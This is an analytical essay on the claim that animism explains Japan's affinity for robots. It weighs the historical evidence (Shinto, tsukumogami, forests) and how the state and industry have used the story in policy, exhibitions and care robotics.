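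Mitsukuni Yoshida, a historian of science, put more weight on Shinto in *The Culture of Anima*, which the car company Mazda published in 1985. He reasoned that everything in the natural environment has a soul, so objects people make from natural materials have one too. In a passage that Kitano quotes in *'Rinri'* (2006), he adds that these souls "come alive" when people first use the objects as tools, and that people often name their tools because they are companions in life and work. One of his examples was workers who named factory robots. The argument from natural materials fits a wooden tool better than a steel robot arm, so this example depends on companionship at work, which people can feel without believing that tools have souls. A guidebook for foreigners that Umesao edited, also in 1985, introduced techno-animism to readers abroad.

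In his 2022 symposium slides, Kureha corrected the common but mistaken belief that the American anthropologist Anne Allison devised the idea in her 2006 book *Millennial Monsters*. According to the anthropologist Fabio Gygi's summary in *Robot Companions*, Allison wrote of an "animist unconscious" in Japan, fed partly by folklore and religion, and found it in cuddly toys, cute characters and stories in which spirits, robots and animals share a world. Later in her book, she says that capitalism itself enchants these goods. Her version depends least on ancient religion, since a company that sells a toy as a friend has good reason to make it seem alive, whatever its customers' ancestors believed.

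Kitano makes the boldest claim about the attitude's age. She writes that people in Japan have believed since prehistoric times that the sun, mountains and trees have spirits, and that they later extended this belief to everyday objects, whose spirits live in harmony with people. In premodern Japan, she says, owners often marked a tool with their name and the date they first used it. People still take broken tools to a temple or shrine for ritual burning, and some take their cars to a shrine at New Year to pray against accidents. In December 2005 the company Tmsuk took Kiyomori, a humanoid robot it had developed with Takanishi's laboratory, to the Munakata Taisha shrine. The prayers there were for robot safety and the success of the robot industry, and a company could say similar prayers for a new warehouse.

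Kitano is also more careful than most proponents of the thesis. She warns that Japan is not a uniform entity, and she distinguishes the spirit of a tool from the independent mind of a robot in Western science fiction. The spirit belongs with the owner, and a robot has an identity only while its owner is using it. On this account, a robot without an owner would have no spirit to respect. In *Animism, Rinri, Modernization; the Base of Japanese Robotics*, a summary of Kitano's work written for an AI ethics institute, Wright (2021) keeps the point about the owner but omits the warning about uniformity. Murakami (2025), in *&lt;Kijin Ba&gt;'s &lt;Rinri&gt; and Social Responsibility*, calls Japan a "robot superpower" that still lacks an ethical code for robots, and also looks to *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, to provide one.

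Umesao, Okuno and Kitano all derive the attitude to machines from an older attitude to nature, so their claim that it is ancient depends on the attitude to nature being ancient. But most of the customs they cite are present-day ones.

### Was there an ancient animist Shinto?

The historian Toshio Kuroda argued in 1981 that, for most of Japanese history, there was no independent religion called Shinto. People honoured kami within Buddhism. In *The Discourse on the "Land of Kami" (Shinkoku) in Medieval Japan*, Kuroda (1996) describes medieval Shinto doctrines as a Buddhist construct. They arose within the dominant religious and political system of the time and drew heavily on the Buddhist teaching of original enlightenment.

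According to Teeuwen and Scheid's *Editors' Introduction*, Kuroda thought that Shinto first gained the status of an independent religion in the Meiji period, which began in 1868, largely because repressive government policies separated it from Buddhism. Independence also cut it off from Buddhist philosophy, and he thought that it declined as a result into "a religion that disavowed being a religion". *The Meanings of Shintō* attributes the image of an ancient and unchanging Shinto to Meiji ideologues, and notes that a student reader on world religions still repeated that image in 1996.

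Kuroda's argument is about a religious system and does not deny that villagers made offerings to a mountain. A defender of techno-animism could answer it by speaking of folk belief instead of Shinto. Several Japanese writers had already made a similar move because, as Gygi explains, Shinto's association with emperor worship before and during the Second World War had made it unattractive to many progressive thinkers. From the 1970s to the 1990s, a loose group of folklorists, anthropologists, scholars of religion and public intellectuals linked Japanese identity to an original religion in which animism was central. The scholar of religion Susumu Shimazono named them the "spiritual intellectuals". Gygi argues that the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson's description of Shinto as a religion in which robots count as living things comes from these writers and not from any ancient source.

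Gygi's main example is the philosopher Takeshi Umehara, who traced "ancient Shinto" to the Jōmon period, roughly 12,000 to 250 BC, and described it as a belief in the spirit of trees, in vitality and in the equality of all beings. Gygi calls most of this speculation. The Jōmon people left no writing, so anyone who attributes a doctrine of equality to them must infer it from objects such as pots and figurines.

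In *Animism Reconsidered*, Umehara (1989) argues that people should rethink animism because human domination of nature is destroying the environment. He also says that Japanese Buddhism, and even Shinto, were ashamed of the label, which he connects with the view in Edward Tylor's *Primitive Culture* that higher religions had left animism behind. If he was right, the religions that roboticists now credit with animism were still reluctant to claim it in 1989.

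Gygi quotes Inken Prohl, a scholar of Japanese religion, who examined the writings of the spiritual intellectuals and concluded in 2002 that it was "highly improbable" that the ancient Japanese had a belief system that could accurately and usefully be called animistic. She reasoned that religion in Japan had developed over a long time, changed often and varied by region. Her conclusion is compatible with local beliefs that a certain tree had a spirit, but it is much harder to reconcile with a single creed that lasted from the Stone Age to modern robotics. Gygi also cites a 2001 study of the earliest local records by Palmer, who found signs of a violent relationship with the gods before people pacified them, which would mean that even the peaceful part of the tradition began as a way of dealing with dangerous gods.

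### Tools with a grudge

The best premodern evidence for spirits in artefacts is the *tsukumogami*, old tools that turn into gods or monsters. Kureha traces them to the *Tsukumogami-ki*, a Muromachi tale in which discarded household tools become monsters and take revenge on their former owners, until Buddhist powers subdue the tools and they repent.

Stories like this one show that people in Japan connected artefacts with spirits before anthropologists and car companies took up the idea, so the simplest form of the historical objection is wrong. But they are poor evidence of friendliness, and Kitano's claim that the spirits of everyday tools are in harmony with human beings does not fit a tradition in which some of those spirits curse their owners.

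The stories also leave it unclear when a tool gets its spirit. A tool becomes a *tsukumogami* only after years of use, so a new robot would not be one. Yoshida thought that the soul came alive at first use. Kitano writes that a tool took on its spiritual existence on the date of first use, which its owner wrote on it, but also that a robot is likely to seem to have its own spirit after serving its owner for many years. The two ideas may have been current in different places, but Kitano presents them as one belief.

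Kitano takes the ritual burning of broken tools as a sign of the bond between owner and tool, and for many people it may be. But the *tsukumogami* also suggest another motive, because anyone who half believes that discarded tools bear grudges has a selfish reason to dispose of them politely. The rite would look the same in either case, so only the people who perform it could explain why they do.

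In one respect, the frightening stories come closer than the friendly customs to treating objects as having moral status. A tool that takes revenge for being thrown out has a grievance, so the storyteller treats it as something that people can wrong. A straw rope on a car doesn't imply that people can wrong the car. The stories don't show that medieval audiences thought they had duties to their tools, but a philosopher looking in Japanese tradition for things that people can wrong would find more in these stories than in the talk of harmony.

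Gygi describes another old practice, which he calls a technology of animation. Buddhist priests open the eyes of a new statue in a ceremony, and worshippers then regard the Buddha as really present in it. Makers of statues of famous abbots sometimes mixed the dead man's ashes into the lacquer and put his bones inside. These techniques would be unnecessary if everyone thought wood and lacquer were already alive. Nor did worshippers expect a consecrated statue to move. According to one legend, in 1082 a statue of the Buddha Amida came down from its altar and joined the priest Eikan as he walked around it. Eikan stopped in astonishment, and Amida looked back and told him that he was slow. The legend treats this as a miracle, which it would not be if statues routinely moved.

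Gygi's examples are old, and some of them concern artefacts that people treated almost as persons. Tea masters, for instance, named their most famous utensils and handed them down for centuries. These were particular objects, though, with a special history or ritual. That tradition would support treating one much-loved robot as special, but it offers little reason to treat every robot on an assembly line the same way.

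### Forests and whales

Supporters of the thesis often attribute the Japanese view of objects to the Japanese view of nature. The roboticist Eiji Nakano told the anthropologist Akinori Kubo that Japan, unlike Europe and the Middle East, has a forest culture, in which people tend to think that things have souls. He considered this the main reason for Japanese people's affinity with robots. Kureha, who reports the interview, compares this kind of claim with the history of Japanese forests.

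He relies mainly on *The Green Archipelago* (1989) by the historian Conrad Totman. Heavy logging brought Japan's forests to a crisis twice before industrialisation, once in antiquity and again in the early modern period, when the damage was especially serious. The Tokugawa shogunate and village communities ended the second crisis by planting trees and restricting felling. Totman attributes these measures to practical concerns rather than a love of nature. The policy does not prove that people lacked reverence for the forest, since they could revere it and still need timber, but any reverence they felt had not prevented the heavy logging.

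The historian Hōjō, whom Kureha also cites, argues that people in Japan have intervened in the forests since the Jōmon period, the same age in which Umehara placed the worship of trees. Bare landscapes were widespread by the late sixteenth century and remained so through the Edo period into modern times. Hōjō says people forgot them because the hills turned green after the Second World War, when foresters planted cedar on a large scale and many villagers left the countryside. People then came to imagine that the traditional village had always stood among trees.

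Advocates of harmony with nature also cite memorial rites for whales. Ikuo Nakamura, a scholar of religion, argues that these rites came from awe and fear. In Kureha's summary, Nakamura says that strong fear of animals was neither kindness towards them nor a wish to live alongside them, and he finds it unrealistic to attribute a late-twentieth-century ideal to ancient and medieval Japan. His contrast may be too sharp, because a whaler could fear a whale's spirit and also be grateful for the meat, and motives may have differed between villages. Still, the communities that held these rites had killed the whales themselves and went on hunting, so the rites are weak evidence of harmony.

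The contrast is no clearer among people today. In the surveys that Kureha cites, more than 70% of Japanese, British and Irish respondents, whatever their religion, agreed that humans, animals and plants are all companions. In another team's comparison of four countries, Chinese respondents tended to see nature as a resource, South Koreans as a partner in coexistence, and Japanese and Americans as scenery. If a sense of partnership with nature carried over to machines, South Koreans should be more inclined than the Japanese to see robots as companions. But in Nomura and colleagues' survey of students, the Koreans had both negative and positive images of robots.

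Environmental philosophers have other objections to the contrast between a Western wish to dominate nature and an Eastern harmony with it. But the historical problem alone is serious for the techno-animism thesis, because people cannot have extended to robots an attitude they did not hold towards nature.

### Why factories filled with robots

Other explanations of Japan's enthusiasm for robots do not depend on an old religion. Miyanaga's 1980s article *Popularity of Robots in Japan* starts from the claim that Japan then had about 70% of the world's robots. She reports an explanation by Yoshinori Sakata, which she says Japanese sociologists generally shared. Large companies hired their core workers, full-time male employees, straight from college and kept them until they retired between 55 and 60. Because these workers rarely left, a company could afford to retrain anyone whose job a robot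 took over and move him to another post. Robots therefore filled gaps in the labour force without threatening existing employees' job security.

This explanation also has the advantage that evidence could prove it wrong. Kureha suggests that the employment system may have mattered more than anyone's attitude to machines. If so, robots introduced now that lifetime employment has broken down may meet resistance, even among people who believe that things have souls.

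The explanation does not cover every case, however. In a passage from Schodt's book *Inside the Robot Kingdom*, reproduced on the blog New Savanna, Joseph Engelberger, an American pioneer of industrial robots, describes a ceremony at a rural factory with thirty-two employees. Two Shinto priests stood at an altar with offerings of fruit, vegetables and fish and blessed a pair of new robots. The general manager asked the staff to welcome their new fellow workers, and everyone clapped when the machines started. Lifetime employment was mainly a practice of large firms, as Miyanaga notes, so it may not explain the good mood in such a small factory. But the priests also blessed the general manager and Engelberger, so their blessing did not depend on any theory about what robots are.

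Officials at Kawasaki, which built the robots in that factory, told Schodt that such consecrations had once been common but had become rare. At the early plants of the robot maker Fanuc, workers had named robots after singers and cartoon characters. At its newer plants the robots had no names, and a young manager explained, "We have too many to name now." If these customs came from a belief that spirits live in all things, they should not have faded as robots became more numerous. The novelty of the early machines explains the pattern better, as Schodt suggests, although he also thinks that animism is more apparent in Japan than elsewhere. Gensuke Okada, who helped to bring robots to Kawasaki, denied that sentiment, religion or tradition had motivated his company. He told Schodt that Japanese industry was "very pragmatic" and wanted to do the work faster and better.

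Okada could speak for managers, but productivity does not explain why children buy toy robots. Miyanaga accepts the explanation from employment but asks why robots were also popular heroes. All five commercial television stations in Tokyo showed robot cartoons, and robots and mechanical monsters filled children's programmes in the late afternoon and early evening. Her answer is cultural but has little to do with animism. She argues that moral training in Japan begins with copying a master's actions, as in flower arranging or karate, and ends when the pupil acts correctly without thinking. A robot that can only copy is at the lowest stage of this process, but it is on the same scale as human beings. She adds that Japanese tradition treats evil as a kind of error rather than a deliberate choice, so people do not expect robots to turn against them out of malice.

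This theory fits the popularity of robots about as well as animism does, so that popularity is weak evidence for either explanation. It also generalises about "the Japanese" just as freely. A simpler possibility is that the attitude came from comics. Mighty Atom is more than twenty years older than Umesao's lecture, and Gygi notes that Robertson found figurines of the character in the offices of many roboticists she interviewed. Engineers who loved a fictional robot as children may have needed no other encouragement. However, according to Kureha, Cosima Wagner (2009) rejects all three of the usual explanations of Japan's supposed affinity with robots, namely animism, the mechanical dolls of the Edo period and comics.

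### A recent tradition can still shape conduct

Historians use the term "invented tradition" for a recent practice or belief that people present as ancient. Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger made the term popular in 1983. The anthropologist Hirofumi Katsuno, whom Gygi quotes, applies it to Japan's humanoid robots, which the state and industry present as culturally authentic. The term also fits the techno-animism thesis if it refers only to the story of unbroken descent. Invented traditions often use old materials, in this case kami, consecrated statues and vengeful tools, but their combination into a single friendly attitude that extends from forests to robots is new.

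An attitude does not have to be old to affect what people do. The New Savanna post that quotes Schodt also describes a video by a Japanese cook whose small daughter spills some rice. The mother angrily tells her that there is a god in the rice, and then that there are seven in each grain. The child may handle rice more carefully for the rest of her life, even if someone made up the seven gods a generation ago. Parents could teach children to respect robots in the same way.

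Miyanaga offers a more general defence, arguing that Japan has actively used its traditions to modernise. She says people can combine old and new elements more easily because they can replace one step of a ritual without disturbing the rest. On this view, the priests who blessed factory robots were adapting a custom as priests have always done, and nobody should accuse them of fraud. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a real tradition never changes. But Miyanaga also asserts that the basic pattern of human relationships in Japan has stayed the same while moral ideology changed. She supports this further claim of continuity with descriptions of the Japan of her own day.

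The historical critique is therefore strongest against claims about the past. Nobody can responsibly write that Shinto has been an unbroken animist religion since prehistory, or that people in Japan lived in harmony with nature until they transferred their affection to machines. The critique does not show that present belief in souls is insincere or rare, and Kureha leaves the origin of that belief to historians of technology and anthropologists. The history of forests also does not settle what people thought about tools, since the *tsukumogami* stories may have developed without any ideal of harmony with nature.

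The surveys of belief cannot show where the belief came from either. Yamagata published her results in 1999 and Takahashi in 2020, after the spiritual intellectuals had spent years telling the public that the Japanese were animists at heart. A student who says that a soul can dwell in a thing may have learned this from a grandmother, a cartoon or a bestseller. If cartoons and bestsellers matter most, the belief is no deeper in the Japanese character than anything else people learn from books and television, and it could spread just as easily in countries that never had kami.

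## How have the Japanese state and industry used the story?

Some critics argue that the Japanese state and the robot industry gain when people call the belief in souls in things ancient. This interests them more than how old the belief is. Their argument combines four claims: that the state promotes robots, that it or its partners do so by telling a story about Japanese culture, that the story helps to preserve ethnic homogeneity and the traditional family, and that the strategy works.

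The evidence for these claims is very uneven. Nobody disputes that the state promotes robots, but its plans justify them far more by labour shortages and foreign competition than by culture. The cultural story appears mainly in exhibitions and in what roboticists say about their work. A 2007 plan presented the traditional family as an ideal, but the number of foreign workers in Japan has more than tripled since 2012, and care homes have made little use of robots.

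### Robertson's argument

The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson made the fullest case against the policy in a 2014 article and in her book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018). She starts with Innovation 25, Prime Minister Shinzō Abe's 2007 plan for a robot-filled Japan by 2025. The plan included an illustrated account of a fictional family, the Inobes, whose name comes from *inobēshon*, the Japanese form of "innovation". In the Society for East Asian Anthropology's *Looking Ahead by Going Back*, Robertson describes how the married couple live with their children and parents in a traditional extended household, or *ie*. A humanoid housekeeper and other robots do the chores and look after the young and the old, while the wife keeps her career by working from home.

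Robertson thinks "renovation" describes this better than "innovation". Women in Japan were avoiding marriage because they did not want to give up their careers and independence to do housework and care for relatives. The planners assumed, she argues, that a woman would be more willing to marry, have more than 1.3 children and live with her in-laws if robots did this work. The plan therefore kept the male-headed household and added machines to it. Robertson calls this "retro-tech", meaning new technology used to preserve an old social order.

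Robertson also connects robots with immigration. Japan was short of carers and could have recruited more abroad, but the state required foreign nurses and carers, mostly from the Philippines and Indonesia, to pass a very difficult exam in Japanese, while it funded research on care robots. She cites national surveys suggesting that people in Japan felt more comfortable living and working with robots than with foreign carers and migrant workers. She concludes that Japan was relying on the robot industry to revive its economy and preserve its supposed ethnic homogeneity.

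This is why talk of citizenship for robots troubles Robertson. Some roboticists and politicians supported the idea, and in 2010 the robot seal Paro received a *koseki*, the family register open only to Japanese nationals. She admits this was a gimmick, but she compares it with how the state treats people. About 900,000 Koreans live in Japan because they or their ancestors came, often forcibly brought, when Korea was a Japanese colony. Only a third have become citizens. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that foreign residents had no legal right to welfare benefits. A robot might therefore acquire civil status before a person who was born in Japan and has always lived there.

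This argument is about priorities and does not show that robots lack moral status, but it does show that official recognition is poor evidence of moral status. Officials can register a toy seal for publicity without considering whether it can be wronged.

Robertson limits the contrast between Japan and other countries. She warns against the stereotype that Japanese people prefer robots to human company, and notes that robot makers often play their promotional videos at ten to thirty times normal speed. She finds the same conservatism in the United States. Advertisements for Jibo, which an MIT-based team introduced in 2014 as "the first family robot", showed it with a white nuclear family in an upper-middle-class home. She concludes that robots in both countries reflect the values of the governments and companies that pay for them. If she is right, Japan's robot household can be explained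 without Shinto.

Robertson nevertheless gave one in her earlier work, and Gygi objects to it. He finds almost identical passages about Shinto in three of her articles, which he otherwise considers excellent. In the 2010 passage he quotes, she writes that kami are present in "human creations, such as dolls, cars and robots". Gygi argues that people who accept such descriptions risk supporting the fantasy of a culturally pure Japan, which Robertson herself criticises.

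His objection doesn't affect most of her argument. A government can exploit a belief people really hold, so Robertson could be right about both the religion and the policy. But the religious explanation weakens her criticism, because it implies that officials were responding to an attitude the public already had. Without that explanation, she could argue that they were trying to create one. She comes closer to this in her 2018 essay, where she explains Paro's register by the way people form bonds within the *ie* and does not mention Shinto.

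### Reasons given in official plans

In the opening chapter of the *New Robot Strategy* (2015), a plan that followed Innovation 25, the Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization gave demographic and economic reasons for promoting robots rather than the cultural story. A quarter of the population was over 65, the working-age population had fallen below 80 million, and social security cost about 109 trillion yen a year. Manufacturing had lost nearly 20 trillion yen in value added over two decades. Japan still supplied about half of the world's industrial robots by value, but China was now installing more of them each year. The officials worried about a country where "craftsmanship enjoys a victory but business suffers a defeat".

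The Cabinet Secretariat's *Summary of Japan's Robot Strategy* (2015) turns these reasons into two aims, resolving social issues and strengthening international competitiveness. The strategy's opening chapter comes closest to a cultural claim when it says that robots have "always been in the spotlight in Japan". Ito also used the word "always", but the chapter goes on to discuss research achievements rather than spirits.

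Japanese officials also called for a "robot barrier-free society", in which people and robots would work together every day. In Japan, "barrier-free" usually describes buildings that disabled people can use, so the phrase implies that something was keeping robots out. In remarks from January 2015 published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, Abe proposed regulatory reform to achieve this society. He warned that if Japan did nothing, it would become a subcontractor of the United States and Europe. In the strategy, officials expected people to gain "a deeper appreciation for robots" largely through routine use in hospitals and nursing care, whereas the techno-animism thesis holds that Japanese people accept robots because they already appreciate them.

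Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's 2016 vision of a society run on networked devices, artificial intelligence and robots. The number refers to four earlier stages, the hunting, farming, industrial and information societies, through which humanity in general, rather than Japan in particular, is supposed to have passed.

The Moonshot programme funds high-risk research with goals for 2050. *Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (Gray, 2026), a Stanford master's thesis based on fieldwork in Japan, quotes two of them. One is to make people "free from limitations of body, brain, space, and time" in an "avatar-symbiotic society". The other is to develop AI robots that learn and adapt without help, grow more intelligent and work beside people. The programme's other goals include a quantum computer and control of the weather, and its planners took their inspiration from high-risk research strategies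 in Europe, the United States and China, according to *Imagining New Futures* (Brødsgaard, 2025). Even so, "symbiotic" may sound like harmony with spirits to a reader who already expects it.

The most recent plans are also mainly economic. The opening chapters of the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) cite population decline, low domestic investment and stagnant wages. They set the goal of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", with an emphasis on "physical AI", which acts through machines. They make one claim about national character, that Japan has cultivated "trustworthiness" in the real world and can reproduce it in AI. This may be cultural essentialism, but it has nothing to do with animism, because a firm can be proud of reliable machines without believing that they have souls.

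The plan also commits the government to a "human-centered AI society". Danit Gal placed South Korea in the tool range of her scale because of a similar emphasis on humans, so by her test the plan would move Japan in the same direction. The plan also acknowledges that the gap in AI use and private investment between Japan and other growing countries had widened by 2025. This is not what one would expect if Japanese culture gave the country a head start with intelligent machines, although adoption depends on much besides attitudes.

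The government revised its robotics strategy in 2026 and now wants 10 million AI-powered robots in use across 18 sectors by 2040 (Ticong, *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040*, 2026). Business Today's *Japan Targets 10 Million AI Robots by 2040 Under New National Strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy is meant to relieve long-term labour shortages and strengthen Japan's own AI industry. Public and private partners could invest up to one trillion yen in a domestic AI model over five years. The strategy is nationalist about who controls the technology, but it is not isolationist. An earlier draft proposed international research centres that would work with overseas partners (Dawn, *Japan to set up global hubs for AI robotics research*, 2026).

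### Where the cultural story appears

People have more reason to tell a religious or cultural story when they want the public to like a particular robot than when they are writing plans for ministries and companies. Selma Šabanović argued in a 2014 study that Japanese researchers build a national "robotics culture" by repeatedly connecting their machines with selected parts of the past. Her examples include the *karakuri*, mechanical dolls of the Edo period. According to Brødsgaard's summary, people rediscovered these dolls in the 1960s and then used them as proof that Japan had always been interested in robots. The dolls' makers had used imported Dutch clockwork, and other countries had automata of their own. Šabanović also reports an expectation that projects linking culture, art and technology would increase public acceptance of new technology, which is one of the few pieces of evidence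 about what the story was meant to achieve.

Mateja Kovacic (2018) found a similar lineage in talk of *monozukuri*, roughly "making things". The word suggests skilled manufacture handed down through generations of craftsmen, with the robot as its latest product. Hirofumi Katsuno was more concerned with foreign customers, and adds in the passage on invented tradition that Gygi quotes that the state and industry hoped to renew "Japan's national image as the source of future robotics technology". Cosima Wagner, who in 2009 had rejected the usual explanations of Japan's supposed affinity for robots, also questioned whether dealing "naturally" with them was a national trait.

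These studies make a good case that people have constructed a national history for robots. But much of that history concerns dolls and craftsmanship, and neither requires a belief in spirits. A company that boasts of its craft tradition flatters Japan, but it does not appeal to animism as Ito and Kitano do. Critics who treat all such boasting as techno-animism make belief in spirits look more influential than it is.

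Brødsgaard's study of the Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo, has the same difficulty. The museum opened in 2001 as part of the government's science policy. Brødsgaard examined its online material and visited twice in 2023, before and after its main robot exhibition reopened. The museum had replaced roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro's lifelike androids with cute companions, such as the furry Keparan, which winks or waves when a visitor holds up a sign. Beyond them, visitors carry a tablet through a model town of the future and consider what would happen if a robot became their friend or took over their work.

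Brødsgaard argues that the museum uses the supposed Japanese love of robots to make one kind of future look natural and desirable. Her description supports the claim that the museum presents the future this way. Children meet friendly robots before they enter the town, and the exhibition treats a future with robots as settled. She gives less evidence that the museum uses the supposed Japanese love of robots to do this. The questions she quotes from the exhibition are about friendship, work and the body, not kami or ancestors. The connection with national culture depends on her reading of cuteness as a Japanese style and on the fact that a national museum is showing mostly Japanese robots.

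Brødsgaard did not study how visitors understood the exhibition, but she cites an earlier report in which some visitors saw robots mainly as convenient tools. They preferred ASIMO, Honda's plainly mechanical humanoid, to one of the androids. People may also feel bad about making a robot do manual labour if it looks exactly like a child. She suggests that such reactions can explain why the museum replaced the androids. If so, the designers were responding to the public's reservations about robots, and "quiet acceptance" does not describe those reservations.

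The animist version of the story was much more explicit at Expo 2025 in Osaka, where Ishiguro produced a pavilion called "Future of Life". In *Future of Life*, Uchiyama describes its first zone as presenting the history of objects that "Japanese have imbued with life". According to Gray, the display ran from *haniwa*, clay figures placed around burial mounds between about 300 and 538, to modern robots. The second zone showed daily life in 2075, and the third, Mahoroba, imagined human beings a thousand years from now. The word "Mahoroba" is an archaic term for an ideal land and appears in the *Kojiki*, a chronicle from 712.

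Gray welcomes this arrangement because it makes robots "inheritors instead of invaders". But the pavilion's sequence of objects does not by itself show an inheritance. A tomb figure may have spiritual importance even if nobody thinks it is alive, and the engineers who built the first robots may not have had *haniwa* in mind. The historian Yulia Frumer has also studied Gakutensoku, a Japanese humanoid from 1928. According to Brødsgaard's summary, she argues that if kami already made every object familiar, designers would not need to give machines a human form to make people comfortable with them. Frumer also found many examples of Japanese people who were terrified of machines before the war.

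*Take part in the Expo from all over the world!* (2025), a flyer from the Japanese research institute ATR, attributes the pavilion's picture of society and "the position of Japanese culture fifty years from now" to many companies and creators, so the pavilion was not simply a government statement. The government did help advertise it through an official magazine, *Highlighting Japan* (2024), which promoted the pavilion by citing its approximately 20 androids and 30 other robots. The Expo is therefore better evidence that the state's partners used the cultural story, with government support, than that the state itself did.

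A guide to the separate national pavilion presents the government's views more directly. In it, METI, the ministry of economy, trade and industry, explains that people use things with care so that these objects "might also live long lives". It hopes that visitors will feel "a uniquely Japanese aesthetic" stirring in them. The same ministry was soon drafting the new robotics strategy, but this part of the guide was about waste and renewal, and officials spoke of the lives of objects here to encourage recycling.

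Companies have a reason to tie robots to a tradition, since customers may pay more for a companion than for an appliance. The founder of Omakase Robotics told Gray that robots should embody *omotenashi*, hospitality that anticipates a guest's needs. He called it a "cultural and emotional bridge". Gray regards this as a real commitment and not a marketing slogan, but it could be both, since a founder may sincerely believe in the feature that distinguishes his product.

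### Foreign workers and the family

Gygi makes the immigration charge even more strongly than Robertson. He argues that techno-animism favours citizenship for familiar robots over citizenship for unfamiliar foreigners, and calls this "a core element" of Abe's anti-immigration policy. He cites Abe's pledge in 2012 to spend 2.39 billion yen on nursing-care robots, and writes that if the robots succeeded, the mostly Filipino nurses who cared for the elderly would become unnecessary. But this was a small sum for a government that meant to replace its foreign carers, since social security cost about 45,000 times as much that year.

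The Abe government's immigration policy is stronger evidence against the charge. Japan had admitted some care workers under trade agreements since 2008. In 2017 the government created a residence status for qualified foreign carers and opened its technical trainee programme to care work. In 2019, the year after Gygi's chapter appeared, it introduced a visa for "specified skilled workers", with nursing care among the eligible fields. In 2025 a later government allowed trainees and holders of this visa to care for people at home, where the Inobes had relied on robots.

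The labour ministry counted about 680,000 foreign workers in all industries in October 2012, shortly before Abe returned to office. By October 2025 there were nearly 2.6 million. This increase is incompatible with the claim that robots kept foreign workers out. It does not show what Abe wanted, however, and he denied that his government had an immigration policy.

It is easier to defend the narrower charge that the state wants foreign labour but does not want foreigners to settle. The skilled-worker visa for care lasts at most five years, and its holders cannot normally bring their families. Carers who pass the national qualifying exam can move to a renewable status and bring a spouse and children, but many will not reach that status. Robertson's comparison between Paro and Korean residents was mainly about membership, so the larger number of workers does not address that complaint. It may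 even make it more pressing, because more people now live in Japan without full membership.

The surveys of comfort with robots and foreign carers need similarly careful interpretation. Someone who prefers a robot to a stranger may still prefer a daughter to either, which would fit the fact that most families in Japan are reluctant to leave elderly relatives to robots. A preference for robots over foreigners may also reflect attitudes to foreigners more than attitudes to robots.

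Robertson's evidence about the family is more direct, because the Inobes appeared in an official plan. Brødsgaard finds many of the same hopes in a report on the Moonshot programme's goal for AI robots, including the hope that robots will reduce women's workload and take over undesirable jobs. But Robertson's description of the Inobes includes no kami or souls in tools, so a government can promote the traditional household, and robots to support it, without appealing to animism.

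The plan did not affect families as its planners had hoped. Japan's fertility rate was about 1.3 births per woman when they invented the Inobes, and by 2024 it had fallen to 1.15. Robots could hardly have changed this, since no family could buy a humanoid housekeeper like the one the Inobes relied on.

### Care robots in use

For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright did fieldwork at a nursing home in Kanagawa Prefecture, near Tokyo, that was trying out three care robots. One of them, Hug, was meant to spare carers' backs by lifting residents. The staff stopped using it after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took time away from residents, and because it could lift only a few of them comfortably.

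Pepper, a humanoid robot, was supposed to lead exercise sessions so that the staff could do other work, but a carer had to stand beside it, copy its movements and repeat its instructions. The staff and residents liked Paro better, but someone had to supervise it. All three machines also needed people to move, clean, start, explain and store them, so they added to the work they were meant to reduce, which was inconvenient for the staff whatever they believed about souls.

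This nursing home's experience was not unusual. James Wright also cites a 2019 national survey of more than 9,000 care institutions, in which only about a tenth had introduced any care robot. He suggests that wider use might even increase the demand for migrant labour, because homes would need more staff to operate the machines and could treat the work as less skilled.

Care robots have improved since that fieldwork, but MLex's *Japan begins drafting national AI robotics strategy, eyes service robot gap* (2026) reports that the industry ministry, METI, began its new strategy by examining why Japan is weak in service robots when it dominates the market for industrial ones. Gray, who is much more hopeful about life with robots, worked as a remote operator for 1X, which builds humanoid robots for the home. She found that human operators made up for what the robots could not yet do, even when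 users thought the machines were acting on their own.

Culture does not easily explain why robots have done better in Japan's factories than in its homes. If an inherited friendliness toward artefacts had made the country's robot industry successful, it should have helped robots that people talk to and touch at least as much as welding arms behind a fence. Industrial robots succeeded because they did a repetitive job well in a place that engineers had arranged for them, and a nursing home is much less predictable.

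### Deliberate use or a convenient fit

"Use" can mean that an official or company chooses the cultural story for its effect on an audience. It can also mean that the story is already in circulation and happens to make a policy more attractive, even if nobody in government repeats it. Critics often present evidence of the second kind of use as evidence of the first.

The story is older than the robot policy, since Umesao gave his lecture 34 years before Innovation 25. Many people who repeat it now seem to believe it. Gray's informants often mentioned Shinto, Buddhism and friendly robots from popular culture when they explained why they were open to artificial beings. She complains that earlier scholars treated such remarks as "discourses to be deconstructed" and missed the commitments behind them. Her complaint is fair against anyone who assumes that roboticists are cynical. But sincerity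 does not make their explanation true, and some of the people she interviewed had a commercial interest in selling robots.

The evidence of deliberate use is better for industry and exhibitions. A car company published Yoshida's book on the souls of tools in 1985, and the designers of the Osaka pavilion chose to begin with clay figures from ancient tombs. Presenting Japan this way to foreign visitors or customers is also self-orientalism, the adoption of an exotic foreign image of one's own country for pride or profit. But a wish to charm an audience is not evidence of a plan to exclude immigrants. Showing such a plan would require a record of an official connecting the story with excluding immigrants, and the plans quoted here connect robots with a shortage of workers instead.

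More likely, the story was simply convenient for the government. Officials who promote robots because the workforce is shrinking benefit when foreign journalists and local engineers say that the Japanese have always been friends with machines, and they lose nothing by leaving the claim uncorrected. To persuade hospitals and care homes, however, the government's 2015 strategy proposed easier rules, cheaper machines and more practice, rather than relying on an ancient affinity.

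## What do robot funerals, family registers and life with robot pets show?

People who say that robots count as persons in Japan often mention a robot seal with a family register, a chatbot with a residence certificate and Buddhist funerals for robot dogs. The register and the certificate were publicity and could not give a machine any legal standing. The funerals are more serious, because some owners grieve for their robots, but holding one does not imply a belief that the robot is a person. Fieldwork with owners, priests and engineers suggests that design, ritual and time spent together make particular robots seem alive, and that people can experience this without believing that everything has a soul.

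### Paro's family register

The seal is Paro, the therapeutic robot whose koseki troubled Robertson. McCoy (2016), in *Research*, reported on a talk Robertson gave about it in Alaska. According to McCoy, the government granted the register in 2010, declared Paro's inventor, Takanori Shibata, its legal father, and gave 7 November 2010 as its date of birth. Robertson told the audience that having a Japanese father entitled Paro to a koseki, which confirmed that "robots have an avenue to citizenship".

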